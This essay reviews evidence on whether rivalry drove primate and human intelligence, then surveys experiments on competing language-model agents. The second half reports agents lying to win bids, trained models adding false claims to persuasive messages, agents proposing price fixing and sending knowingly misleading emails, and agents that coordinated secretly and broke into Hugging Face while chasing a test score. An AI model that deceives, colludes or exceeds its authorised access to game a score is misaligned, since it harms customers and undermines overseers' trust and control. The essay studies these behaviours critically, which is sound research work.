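No AI experiment has yet shown that competing with rivals that adapt produces broad ability, so supporters of competition rely heavily on the claim that it already did so once, in evolution. Leibo and colleagues use evolution as a model for autocurricula, and Ngo based his two stages of training on it. Byrnes doubts that developers need to repeat evolution. If rivalry made our ancestors intelligent, that would still show that competition can produce intelligence, but biologists disagree about whether rivalry did.

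### Social chess

Humphrey (1976), in *The social function of intellect*, asked why apes seem so much cleverer than their daily lives require. In laboratories they solve problems by reasoning, but the wild gorillas he watched for two months did little except eat, sleep and play. Wild chimpanzees use probes to get termites out of their mounds, but they learn the technique by trial and error or by copying an older animal, so it takes little reasoning.

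Humphrey thought the hard problems in an ape's life came from other apes. He suggested that life on Robinson Crusoe's island became really demanding only when Man Friday arrived. An ape benefits from keeping its group together and from outmanoeuvring the other members, who react to whatever it does. As in chess, it has to consider several moves, the possible replies to each, and its own next moves.

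Humphrey described two pressures that make social life harder. First, young apes learn from their elders, so selection favours long childhoods and groups that keep their older members. Such groups have many dependants and plenty of reasons to quarrel over food and mates. Second, an animal's adversaries belong to its own breeding population, so if outwitting them leads to more offspring, the genes that helped will spread and the next generation will face cleverer adversaries. Humphrey called this a "ratchet". He expected it to stop when social arguments took up too much time, since an animal that socialises all morning has to be twice as productive in the afternoon.

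Humphrey thought that sympathy limits selfishness in social animals and that the main role of intellect was to hold society together, so rivalry was only part of his theory.

Humphrey also thought that social intelligence carried over to other problems, though sometimes badly. A gambler who keeps betting on red after a run of losses is treating the roulette wheel like a person who will eventually give in. But plants do respond to a gardener, and he suggested that farming may have begun when people applied social habits of thought to them. If so, social skills did transfer to other problems in our own species. Humphrey gave examples of this but did not test it.

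### Deceivers, companions and arms races

Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten developed the competitive side of Humphrey's idea under the name "Machiavellian intelligence". On this view, primates compete with group members for food and mates, often by deceiving them. For instance, a young monkey might scream as if attacked so that its mother chases a rival away from food. Natural selection then favours animals that can detect deception and, as detection improves, better deceivers.

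Species that deceive more often tend to have a relatively larger neocortex, the outer part of the brain that handles much of its complex processing. But *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?* (2017) objects that the theory doesn't explain why primates live in close groups if other members will exploit them.

Robin Dunbar's social brain hypothesis puts more weight on keeping track of relationships. A group of 10 animals contains 45 pairs, and a group of 50 contains 1,225. Larger groups should therefore favour larger brains, and if larger brains let animals manage still larger groups, group size and brain size can drive each other up. Primates that live in larger groups do tend to have a larger neocortex relative to the rest of the brain, which supports the hypothesis.

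Many of those relationships are friendly. According to The Montreal Review's *Machiavellian intelligence in primates and Machiavelli*, the primatologist Frans de Waal was uncomfortable calling his chimpanzees Machiavellian, because making peace with a rival and returning favours also take a great deal of intelligence. *The coevolution of cognition and sociality* (2025) describes the alternative "Vygotskian" hypothesis that the need to cooperate and communicate drove cognitive evolution, especially in humans.

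Dawkins and Krebs, in *Arms races between and within species* (1979), described a more general loop. When predators improve, selection favours prey that can escape them, which then favours better predators. The two sides may not evolve equally fast, because a hare that loses a chase dies while a fox that loses one only misses a meal, so selection may act more strongly on hares. Arms races can also take place within a species, as in Humphrey's account. Arms races don't have to favour intelligence, since hares can respond to faster foxes by evolving longer legs.

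### Predator and prey robots

Arms races don't always escalate. Simione and Nolfi (2019), in *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*, quote other outcomes that Dawkins and Krebs foresaw: one side may die out, one or both may reach an optimum, or the two may cycle forever. Researchers can simulate evolution to see which of these happens.

Nolfi and Floreano (1998), in *Co-evolving predator and prey robots*, evolved controllers for two small wheeled robots, mostly in simulation. The predator had a camera, while the prey was twice as fast but could sense only nearby objects. The researchers tested each generation's 100 predators and 100 prey against recent champions from the other side. The best 20 of each kind then produced five slightly altered copies apiece.

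The two robot populations cycled through the same strategies. Predators that chased did well against prey that sat still by a wall, so the prey evolved to drive around fast. Predators then did better by waiting for the prey to come to them. That made sitting still safe again, and chasing soon returned. Averaged over ten runs, later robots were no better than earlier ones against the full range of opponents. When the prey had a camera too, both sides improved for longer, because the prey could refine their escapes instead of switching to a different strategy.

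In an arena with 13 obstacles, Nolfi and Floreano also evolved new predators against a champion prey that never changed. In eight of ten runs, even the best of these predators caught it less than 15% of the time. By comparison, predators that had evolved alongside their prey caught the best prey at least 25% of the time in nine of ten runs.

This is evidence that adapting rivals can help, but the fixed prey was an expert from the start, so the first predators were far outmatched. A person might have solved this by supplying gradually harder prey. In the study's three other set-ups, evolving against a fixed champion quickly produced robots that could beat it. Like the program that learned to beat KataGo, these robots only had to find one opponent's weakness.

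Simione and Nolfi ran a similar contest for 150,000 generations. With ordinary coevolution, the robots made no lasting progress after the first 10,000. They then had 10 robots evolve against 10 opponents for 100 generations before testing them against all 80 opponents. The wider test weeded out robots that had improved against the 10 by getting worse against the rest.

Under this procedure, predators from the last generation scored about 0.25 against prey from their own generation and 0.6 against prey from generation 10,000, where a higher score means a faster catch. The robots' movements also became more complex for about 90,000 generations, as measured by how much their speed and turning varied, but this kind of complexity is quite different from intelligence.

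Under natural selection, an animal that beats the rivals it meets leaves more offspring, even if it would lose to others. But wild animals face more varied opponents and surroundings than two robots in a pen, and this may stop some populations from cycling through the same strategies. Robot experiments give mixed evidence on whether variety helps. Nolfi and Floreano saw a slight benefit from using five different arenas, but Simione and Nolfi found that adding an obstacle made no difference to progress.

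In *Competitive Co-Evolutionary Robotics*, Floreano, Nolfi and Mondada (1998) argued that this kind of contest could lead to machines "capable of setting their own goals". Their predator and prey robots developed good ways to chase and escape, but the researchers had set those goals.

### A simulated contest for mates

*The dynamics of Machiavellian intelligence* (Gavrilets and Vose, 2006) presents a model closer to the human case. Its simulated individuals have genes for learning ability (*a*) and brain capacity (*c*), roughly the number of social strategies they can hold. More of either trait requires a larger brain, which lowers the chance of surviving to adulthood.

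A male learns a strategy from others at a rate proportional to a/π, where π is the strategy's complexity. He learns more slowly as the number of strategies he knows rises relative to c. Each strategy has a value in contests with other males, and the male whose strategies have the higher total value usually wins. Males that win more contests have more offspring. The model leaves out competition between females.

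The population starts with no learning ability or capacity and barely changes for thousands of generations. Each trait is useful only in combination with the other, and only once someone has a strategy to copy, so a mutation in just one makes the brain a greater burden without any benefit. Growth typically starts after 5,000 to 25,000 generations, when both traits happen to last long enough together for their owners to learn something and win contests. After that, better learners keep beating their rivals, and both traits reach high levels within another 5,000 to 10,000 generations.

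Learning ability levels off when the disadvantages of a larger brain cancel out the benefit of winning more mates. Capacity rises to the maximum that the model allows. Both are lower when winning brings fewer mates. In one set of simulations, Gavrilets and Vose reduced the number of females that a male who won every contest could fertilise from 20 to 5. Average capacity fell from 57.0 to 47.5, out of a maximum of 64, and learning ability fell from 0.36 to 0.30.

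The simulated males came to know many strategies, but rivalry didn't make those strategies more sophisticated. The strategies became simpler over time because simple ones spread faster than complex ones, even though complex ones were generally worth more in a contest.

Gavrilets and Vose present the model as a test of whether the hypothesis is plausible, not as proof. The same mechanism might work without rivalry. *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains* (2020) argues that any skill could drive brain growth if it is mentally demanding, learned from others and helpful for reproduction, as making stone tools would be.

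Cooperation can also start an arms race in intelligence. McNally, Brown and Jackson (2012), in *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence*, simulated players with small neural networks in games where cooperation pays but each player is tempted to exploit the other. Selection favoured more intelligent players, and their strategies led selection to favour still greater intelligence. Because the players' interests partly align in these games, the result supports a role for social life in general more than for zero-sum rivalry.

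### Fruit, leaves and group size

These models show what could have happened. Humphrey suggested finding out what did happen by checking whether species with more complex societies are more intelligent. He knew of apparent exceptions, such as orang-utans, which seem highly intelligent but have fairly simple social lives. He also complained that nobody had agreed on how to measure either quality. Later researchers have mostly used group size as a stand-in for social complexity and brain size for intelligence.

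Alex DeCasien recalls in *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size* that the social brain hypothesis seemed convincing in undergraduate classes. DeCasien then led a study that challenged it, *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality* (2017), which used a much larger sample of primates than earlier work. After accounting for body size and how closely the species were related, the researchers found that diet predicted brain size but several measures of sociality did not. Fruit-eaters had larger brains than leaf-eaters.

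Fruit could matter because finding it takes memory and planning. It also provides more energy than leaves, which may allow a fruit-eater to support a larger brain. Only the first explanation makes diet a reason for intelligence to evolve. DeCasien said in the World Economic Forum's *Forget social lives, our brain size could all be down to diet* (2017) that foraging, social structure and cognition had probably evolved together.

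Defenders of the social brain hypothesis reply that the answer depends on how brain size is measured. *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates* (Shultz and Dunbar, 2022) reviewed 44 published analyses and found that sociality and cognitive ability were consistently associated with the absolute size of the brain and neocortex, while diet was associated with brain size relative to the body. A gorilla has a much larger brain than a capuchin monkey, but a smaller one for its weight. If intelligence depends mainly on total processing power, the 2017 study used the wrong measure.

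Shultz and Dunbar also found that most social and ecological traits vary together across primates, which makes their effects hard to separate. That may be why other studies find evidence for both kinds of influence. Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022) reached this conclusion in *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution*. In *Why big brains?* (2021), diet appeared in every best-fitting model for primates, but two measures of sociality were also linked to brain size.

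The relative influence of social demands and foraging can also differ between parts of the brain. *Linking the evolution of two prefrontal brain regions to social and foraging challenges in primates* (2024) used population density as a proxy for social demands and daily travel distance as a proxy for the difficulty of foraging. The two had similar effects on the size of the frontal pole, at the very front of the brain. Population density had a much smaller effect on the size of the brain as a whole.

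The hypothesis has weaker support outside primates. *Sociality, ecology and developmental constraints predict variation in brain size across birds* (Hardie and Cooney, 2022) studied 1,886 species and found that social bonds and territoriality had the opposite effects to those the hypothesis predicts. Among carnivores, bears have relatively large brains but mostly live alone. *Multiple Determinants of Whole and Regional Brain Volume among Terrestrial Carnivorans* (2012) found no link between sociality and overall brain size, though more social species did have a relatively larger cerebrum, the part of the brain that includes the neocortex.

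None of these studies measures rivalry directly. Group size counts allies and offspring as well as competitors, so even a perfect correlation with brain size wouldn't show that competition caused larger brains.

### Why the human brain tripled in size

Human brain expansion happened only once, and researchers can't rerun it without rivals to see whether brains would still have grown. In *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025) therefore recommend turning each hypothesis into a model that predicts brain and body sizes, then seeing which model best fits the data on human ancestors and their relatives.

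Mauricio González-Forero and Andy Gardner published a model of this kind in 2018. It calculated the brain size that would evolve, given the energy brain tissue uses and the kinds of challenges individuals face. The model produced brains and bodies of modern human size when individuals faced nature alone in 60% of challenges, cooperated against nature in 30%, and competed in groups against other groups in 10%. Competition between individuals, which drives both Humphrey's ratchet and the contests for mates in Gavrilets and Vose's model, seemed to have been unimportant.

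These percentages describe the mix of challenges that best reproduced human measurements. They don't mean that ecology caused 60% of the growth.

A later model, described in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024), reproduced the brain and body sizes of seven species in the human lineage without direct selection for larger brains. Brain size in the model was genetically linked to the development of ovarian follicles, which release eggs, so selection for fertility enlarged the brain as a side effect. The link arose only under certain conditions, including a challenging environment and culture that seemed to accumulate over generations.

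Ecology still matters in the 2024 model, but not because individuals with larger brains were better at solving ecological problems. If the model is right, it undermines the simplest versions of both the ecological and social explanations. But both models are about brain size, and rivalry could have changed how brains work without making them larger.

Rivalry plausibly contributed to primate intelligence, probably alongside foraging, cooperation and learning from others. The evidence doesn't show that it was the main cause, and it is still unclear why human brains grew so much. Evolution is a weak precedent for training AI systems mainly through competition, because our ancestors competed while also finding food, raising children and teaching one another, and nobody knows which of these activities were necessary for our intelligence to evolve.

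## Do AI systems become more self-driven when they compete?

It is unclear from evolution what rivalry does to a mind, but researchers have recently had language model agents compete in several experiments and watched how they behave. The results are easy to misread because competition could change an agent in three different ways.

Suppose an agent runs a small online shop and a rival shop opens. The agent may adopt a harsher tactic, such as exaggerating what its products can do. It may show initiative by checking the rival's prices every night without being asked. Or it may keep trying to undercut the rival after the owner has closed the agent's shop, in which case beating the rival may have become a goal in itself.

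These changes can occur separately. An agent that has to write an advertisement can lie in it without taking more initiative, and an agent can take a lot of initiative while working honestly towards a goal someone else set. Most of the experiments measured lying.

### Bidding for work

*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents that revise their own methods become more deceptive. Two agents bid for a job, and a client chooses one based only on what they say. Each bidder has a private profile listing its true skills, costs and speed. In one of the 50 scenarios, a clothing brand wants a website within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder is a junior developer who needs 21 days, and the other is a senior developer who charges at least $6,500. Neither can meet the client's terms, so both have a reason to lie.

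The language model GPT-4o plays both the client and an auditor that has access to the private profiles and counts false claims. After a session, the agent reads the record, analyzes why it won or lost, and rewrites its own instructions. It does this only once, and the model's weights stay the same.

The researchers tested six models with prompts that neither allowed nor forbade deception. On average, the agents won 6% of contests before their methods were revised and 37% afterwards. The share of sessions with at least one lie rose from 88% to 94%, and the share of turns containing a lie rose from 48% to 63%.

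Part of this change may be an artefact of the bidding format. The "before" figures match those from a format in which each agent makes one bid and cannot reply. Both bidders won so rarely in that format that the client must usually have hired neither, whereas in live debates it always hired one. If the revised agents bid in the longer format, they would have won more often even without the revision. The figures for lying are also odd, because the two measures should be equal in a single-turn session.

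Ying and colleagues then tried to steer how agents revised their methods, using three models and ten scenarios. The agents' original prompt allowed deception, but some agents also received advice not to lie, because getting caught would ruin their reputation. With this advice, Gemini 2.5 Pro won every contest and lied in about 40% of its turns, compared with 82% when it revised its methods freely. But Gemini and another model, Kimi-K2, told more lies in total even though they lied in fewer turns, with more than five lies per session instead of about 3.7.

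The researchers also took the instructions that agents had written after one scenario and used them in nine others. Gemini and Qwen3-Max won every contest using instructions they wrote when encouraged to deceive, while Qwen won 67% using those it wrote when advised to be honest. Ying and colleagues conclude that deception carries over to new situations better than honesty does. But the methods developed under the honesty advice also carried over fairly well, since agents with unrevised instructions won only 11% to 22%.

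The agents in this experiment used harsher tactics and seem to have chosen them deliberately. When Gemini revised its methods freely, it explicitly chose deception in its reflections 80% of the time. The experiment provides little evidence of initiative, because the researchers told the agents when to reflect and what to revise. It also can't show that competition caused the lying, because the researchers never tested a lone bidder, which would also have a reason to lie if it couldn't meet the deadline.

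### Training for customers, votes and attention

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) went further and changed the weights of two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. They trained the models to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, the model wrote two messages. Twenty simulated people, played by GPT-4o-mini with different personalities, then chose the one they preferred.

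The simpler training method made the model more likely to produce the message the majority chose. A second method, text feedback, also trained the model to predict what each person had thought of the two messages. The researchers then tested the models on 1,024 new items per task and used GPT-4o to check for false or harmful content. The table shows the results for text feedback.

| Task | Model | Wins against its untrained version (%) | Messages with false content, before training (%) | After training (%) |
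|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5 | 0.91 | 1.27 |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0 | 5.70 | 7.23 |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5 | 1.66 | 4.79 |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4 | 7.78 | 5.53 |

False content increased in five of the six cases, even though the prompts included instructions to stay truthful. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. Another changed the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. Populist language in election messages increased by about two percentage points for Llama and three for Qwen. Encouragement of harmful behaviour in social media posts also increased, from a low starting level.

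Success and dishonesty are less closely linked than the paper's summary implies. It pairs a 6.3% rise in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the sales figure comes from the simpler method and the deception figure from text feedback. With the simpler method, Llama's sales gain came with only a 5.7% rise in false claims, from 2.28% to 2.41% of pitches. Qwen made more false claims but hardly sold more, and Llama got more attention on social media while spreading less false information. Some large percentage increases are also small in absolute terms. Qwen's 40% rise in false sales claims was about four more pitches out of 1,024.

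The gain in persuasiveness seems to extend to real people, who preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches to the untrained version's in 56.2% of 925 comparisons.

The harsher tactics that El and Zou found therefore came from training. Each model wrote one message when asked, so it had no chance to show initiative. The models also didn't train against a rival that adapted. Both messages came from the same model, much like the eight answers in DeepSeek's training method, and the audience's taste didn't change. A model trained on an audience's ratings of one message at a time might pick up the same exaggerations.

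### The same models with and without rivals

*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test of competition itself. In its simulation, usually four agents at a time run vending machines at the same location for a simulated year. Each agent starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee, orders stock and sets its own prices. The agents can also email one another and exchange money or goods. Twelve of the models had run a vending business alone in a companion simulation, so the researchers could compare each of those models with and without rivals.

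The models made an average profit of $3,076 when they ran a business alone and $1,447 when they competed with rivals. Nine models earned less with rivals and three earned slightly more. Businesses that share customers can be expected to earn less, so the lower profits don't show that the agents ran their businesses worse.

The agents' activity is better evidence of initiative. They made about 5.7 tool calls (actions such as checking stock or changing a price) a day, both alone and against rivals, and divided them similarly between pricing, stock and the search for suppliers. The clearest difference was that 2.3% of calls among rivals were emails to competitors, which a lone agent can't send. Competition therefore didn't make the agents noticeably more active. But the number of calls is only a rough measure of initiative, because an agent could set itself more ambitious subgoals without making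 more calls.

Li and colleagues also examined 2,583 emails between competing agents, this time from 13 models. Using a language model as a judge and checks against the simulation's records, they flagged 12.6% of the emails for threats, manipulation, attempted price fixing or false statements of fact. In one email, Claude Opus 4.6 proposed that competitors all charge $2.50 for standard items and $3 for water. The agents' instructions were to run a profitable business and didn't mention deception or collusion.

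Many of the flagged emails may have been mistakes. About 65% contained false statements of fact, mostly about past payments or deliveries. The judge could read a summary of the agent's reasoning for 131 of these and found no stated intention to deceive. Without the false statements, the rate falls to 4.4%. But the judge also found 69 emails that looked innocent although the agent's reasoning showed it knew it was misleading the recipient.

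Agents working alone have no competitors to write to, so there is no equivalent of the 12.6% rate for them. But they do write to suppliers, so comparing how honestly each model deals with suppliers when alone and when competing would show whether rivals make it less honest.

Competition doesn't seem to have made the agents behave steadily worse. The odds that an email was misaligned, meaning that it contained any of these kinds of misconduct, fell by about 10% for every 30 simulated days. The odds also fell for individual agents, so the decline wasn't only due to the worst ones going bankrupt. However, agents tended to respond in kind, and the odds were 1.65 times as high if the same competitor had recently sent a misaligned email.

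More capable models were no more likely to misbehave. When Li and colleagues ranked the 12 models by their profit alone, the ranking had almost no correlation with the rate of misaligned emails (−0.07), though 12 models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. Stronger models didn't single out weaker ones either. Capability mattered more for profit, since the most capable models generally lost the most when they had to compete.

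Agents can show much more initiative than this without competing with one another. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the AI company Hugging Face. METR found that about 700 of them took part after coordinating on an unauthorised message board, and that they seemed to be trying mainly to work out how the test was scored. The agents showed persistent initiative in pursuing a score, but the incident doesn't show that rivalry produced it. They were working together, and OpenAI doesn't publish enough about its training methods to show whether they had ever trained against rivals.

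### Rivals that hold back

Competitors can gain by cooperating, as Claude's price-fixing proposal illustrates. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) studied two games in which theory predicts that self-interested players won't cooperate. One is a version of the Cournot game, a standard model of competition between firms. In effect, two agents each buy some of a good that is worth 15 a unit to them, and the price per unit equals the total amount they buy.

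If each agent buys 5 units, the price is 10 and each gains 5 × (15 − 10) = 25. Neither can do better by changing only its own order, which makes this a Nash equilibrium. If both cut their orders to 3.75, the price falls to 7.5 and each gains about 28. But either could then gain about 32 by raising its order to 5.6 while the other stayed at 3.75, so an agreement to cut orders is hard to sustain.

Two agents running on Google's Gemini Pro sustained it for a while. Both started by ordering 5. One cut its order to 4 in the second round, and by the fifth round both were ordering 3.75. When the researchers made one agent's opponent order too much, the agent retaliated, then returned to 3.75 after the opponent cut its order.

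This cooperation depended heavily on the prompt. Agents told to maximise their profit for the current round alone settled at the selfish equilibrium. Agents told to maximise their total over several rounds changed their orders only slowly. In the other game, where agents bid for shares of a resource, the prompt for cooperation explained that everyone would gain from lower bids. It also advised the agents to signal with a low bid, match low bids from others and punish anyone who took advantage. Cooperation under such a prompt mostly shows that the model can follow a good strategy.

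Cooperation also broke down when several agents could see only the total of everyone's actions, or when the good was worth much more to one agent than to the other. Yao and colleagues attribute the agents' restraint largely to reasoning about fairness, because the agents often mentioned fairness in their written reasoning.

Cooperative strategies can also do well under selection. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) had four recent models write strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players score 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, that player scores 5 and the other scores 0. A player therefore scores more in a single round by defecting, whatever the other player does. The models wrote separate sets of aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies. The same models, or others from the same company, then turned the strategies into programs.

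Populations of 12 agents then evolved until all the agents had the same attitude, with more successful agents more likely to be copied. When populations began with equal numbers of each attitude, they most often ended up cooperative for 10 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt, and neutral for the other two. They ended up aggressive in 2% to 27% of runs, below the 33% expected by chance.

The results were much worse when eight of the 12 agents started out aggressive and 10% of moves flipped at random, with aggression taking over in 52% to 77% of runs. Chance alone would give 67%, since two-thirds of the agents started out aggressive, and only three of the 12 combinations exceeded that.

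Prompts affected the results here too. From an equal start, aggression took over in 2% of runs when Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote its strategies directly, and in 23% when it first criticised and rewrote them. The experiment gives some evidence against Hendrycks's expectation that selection favours selfishness. But it can't show which attitude the models would have chosen for themselves, because Zúñiga Bolívar assigned the attitudes.

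Kumar, Singh and colleagues (2026) let two sides keep adapting in *Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game*. Three agents followed written rules for cooperators and three followed written rules for free-riders. Agents could put money into a shared pot, which grew by half before all six split it equally, so each dollar returned only 25 cents to the agent that contributed it. Agents could also pay to punish others. A language model rewrote each side's rules in turn for 30 generations.

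The cooperators' score rose from 0.370 to 0.777 and the free-riders' from 0.177 to 0.782. It looks as if the free-riders learned to cooperate under pressure from their rivals, but the scoring explains much of this. Each side's score was

S = 0.5P + 0.3V − 0.2C

where P measured use of the shared pot, V was always 1 in this game, and C was the rate of free-riding within the side. The highest possible score was 0.8, and a side could approach it only by contributing. When the researchers instead rewarded the free-riders purely for lowering the cooperators' score, the cooperators averaged about 0.2 and never recovered.

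A second experiment, in which two sides gathered resources on a grid, shows that having opponents nearby isn't enough to create rivalry. When the researchers scored each side separately, the two sides' results had almost no correlation (0.088), and the supposed attackers mostly worked on their own building projects. They were under pressure to harm their opponents only when their score was their own result minus the other side's. Most of Kumar and colleagues' results come from single runs, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the rules clearly depended on the scoring.

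### When the job is over

None of these experiments applied the persistence test, which checks whether a behaviour continues after it stops serving the assigned goal. The experiment by Yao and colleagues came closest, though it wasn't designed to. In their Cournot game, restraint could raise an agent's later profits only while rounds remained. One agent raised its order to 4.5 in round 9, and in the final round an agent ordered 5.25, the most profitable selfish reply. The restraint was therefore probably a means to higher profits, despite the reasoning about fairness.

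The experiments on deception would be harder to adapt. El and Zou could ask their trained models for a plain product summary, with no customer to win over. If the models still invented details, that would show the habit continued even when it served no purpose. But a model that writes only one message can't try another way to reach a goal when someone blocks its usual method. Ying and colleagues could tell a bidder that the client had already signed a contract with someone else, then see whether it kept trying to win the job. They would first have to remove its rewritten instructions, because an agent that continued might just be following them.

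The strategies in Zúñiga Bolívar's populations can't pass the test because they are fixed programs that choose between two moves. An aggressive one would keep defecting for as long as someone ran it.

The vending simulation is the best place to try the test, because its agents have money, tools and months to act. Halfway through the year, the owner could close the business, ask the agent to hand over its cash and tell it that profits no longer count. If the agent kept trading or hid some of the money, researchers would need further tests to rule out misunderstanding or habit as the cause. Running the same test on agents that had worked alone would show whether rivals made a difference.

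Even this would test only how a year of competition affects an agent whose weights never change. To test Ngo's worry about motives instilled during training, researchers would have to compare how models trained with rivals and models trained without them run the same shop.
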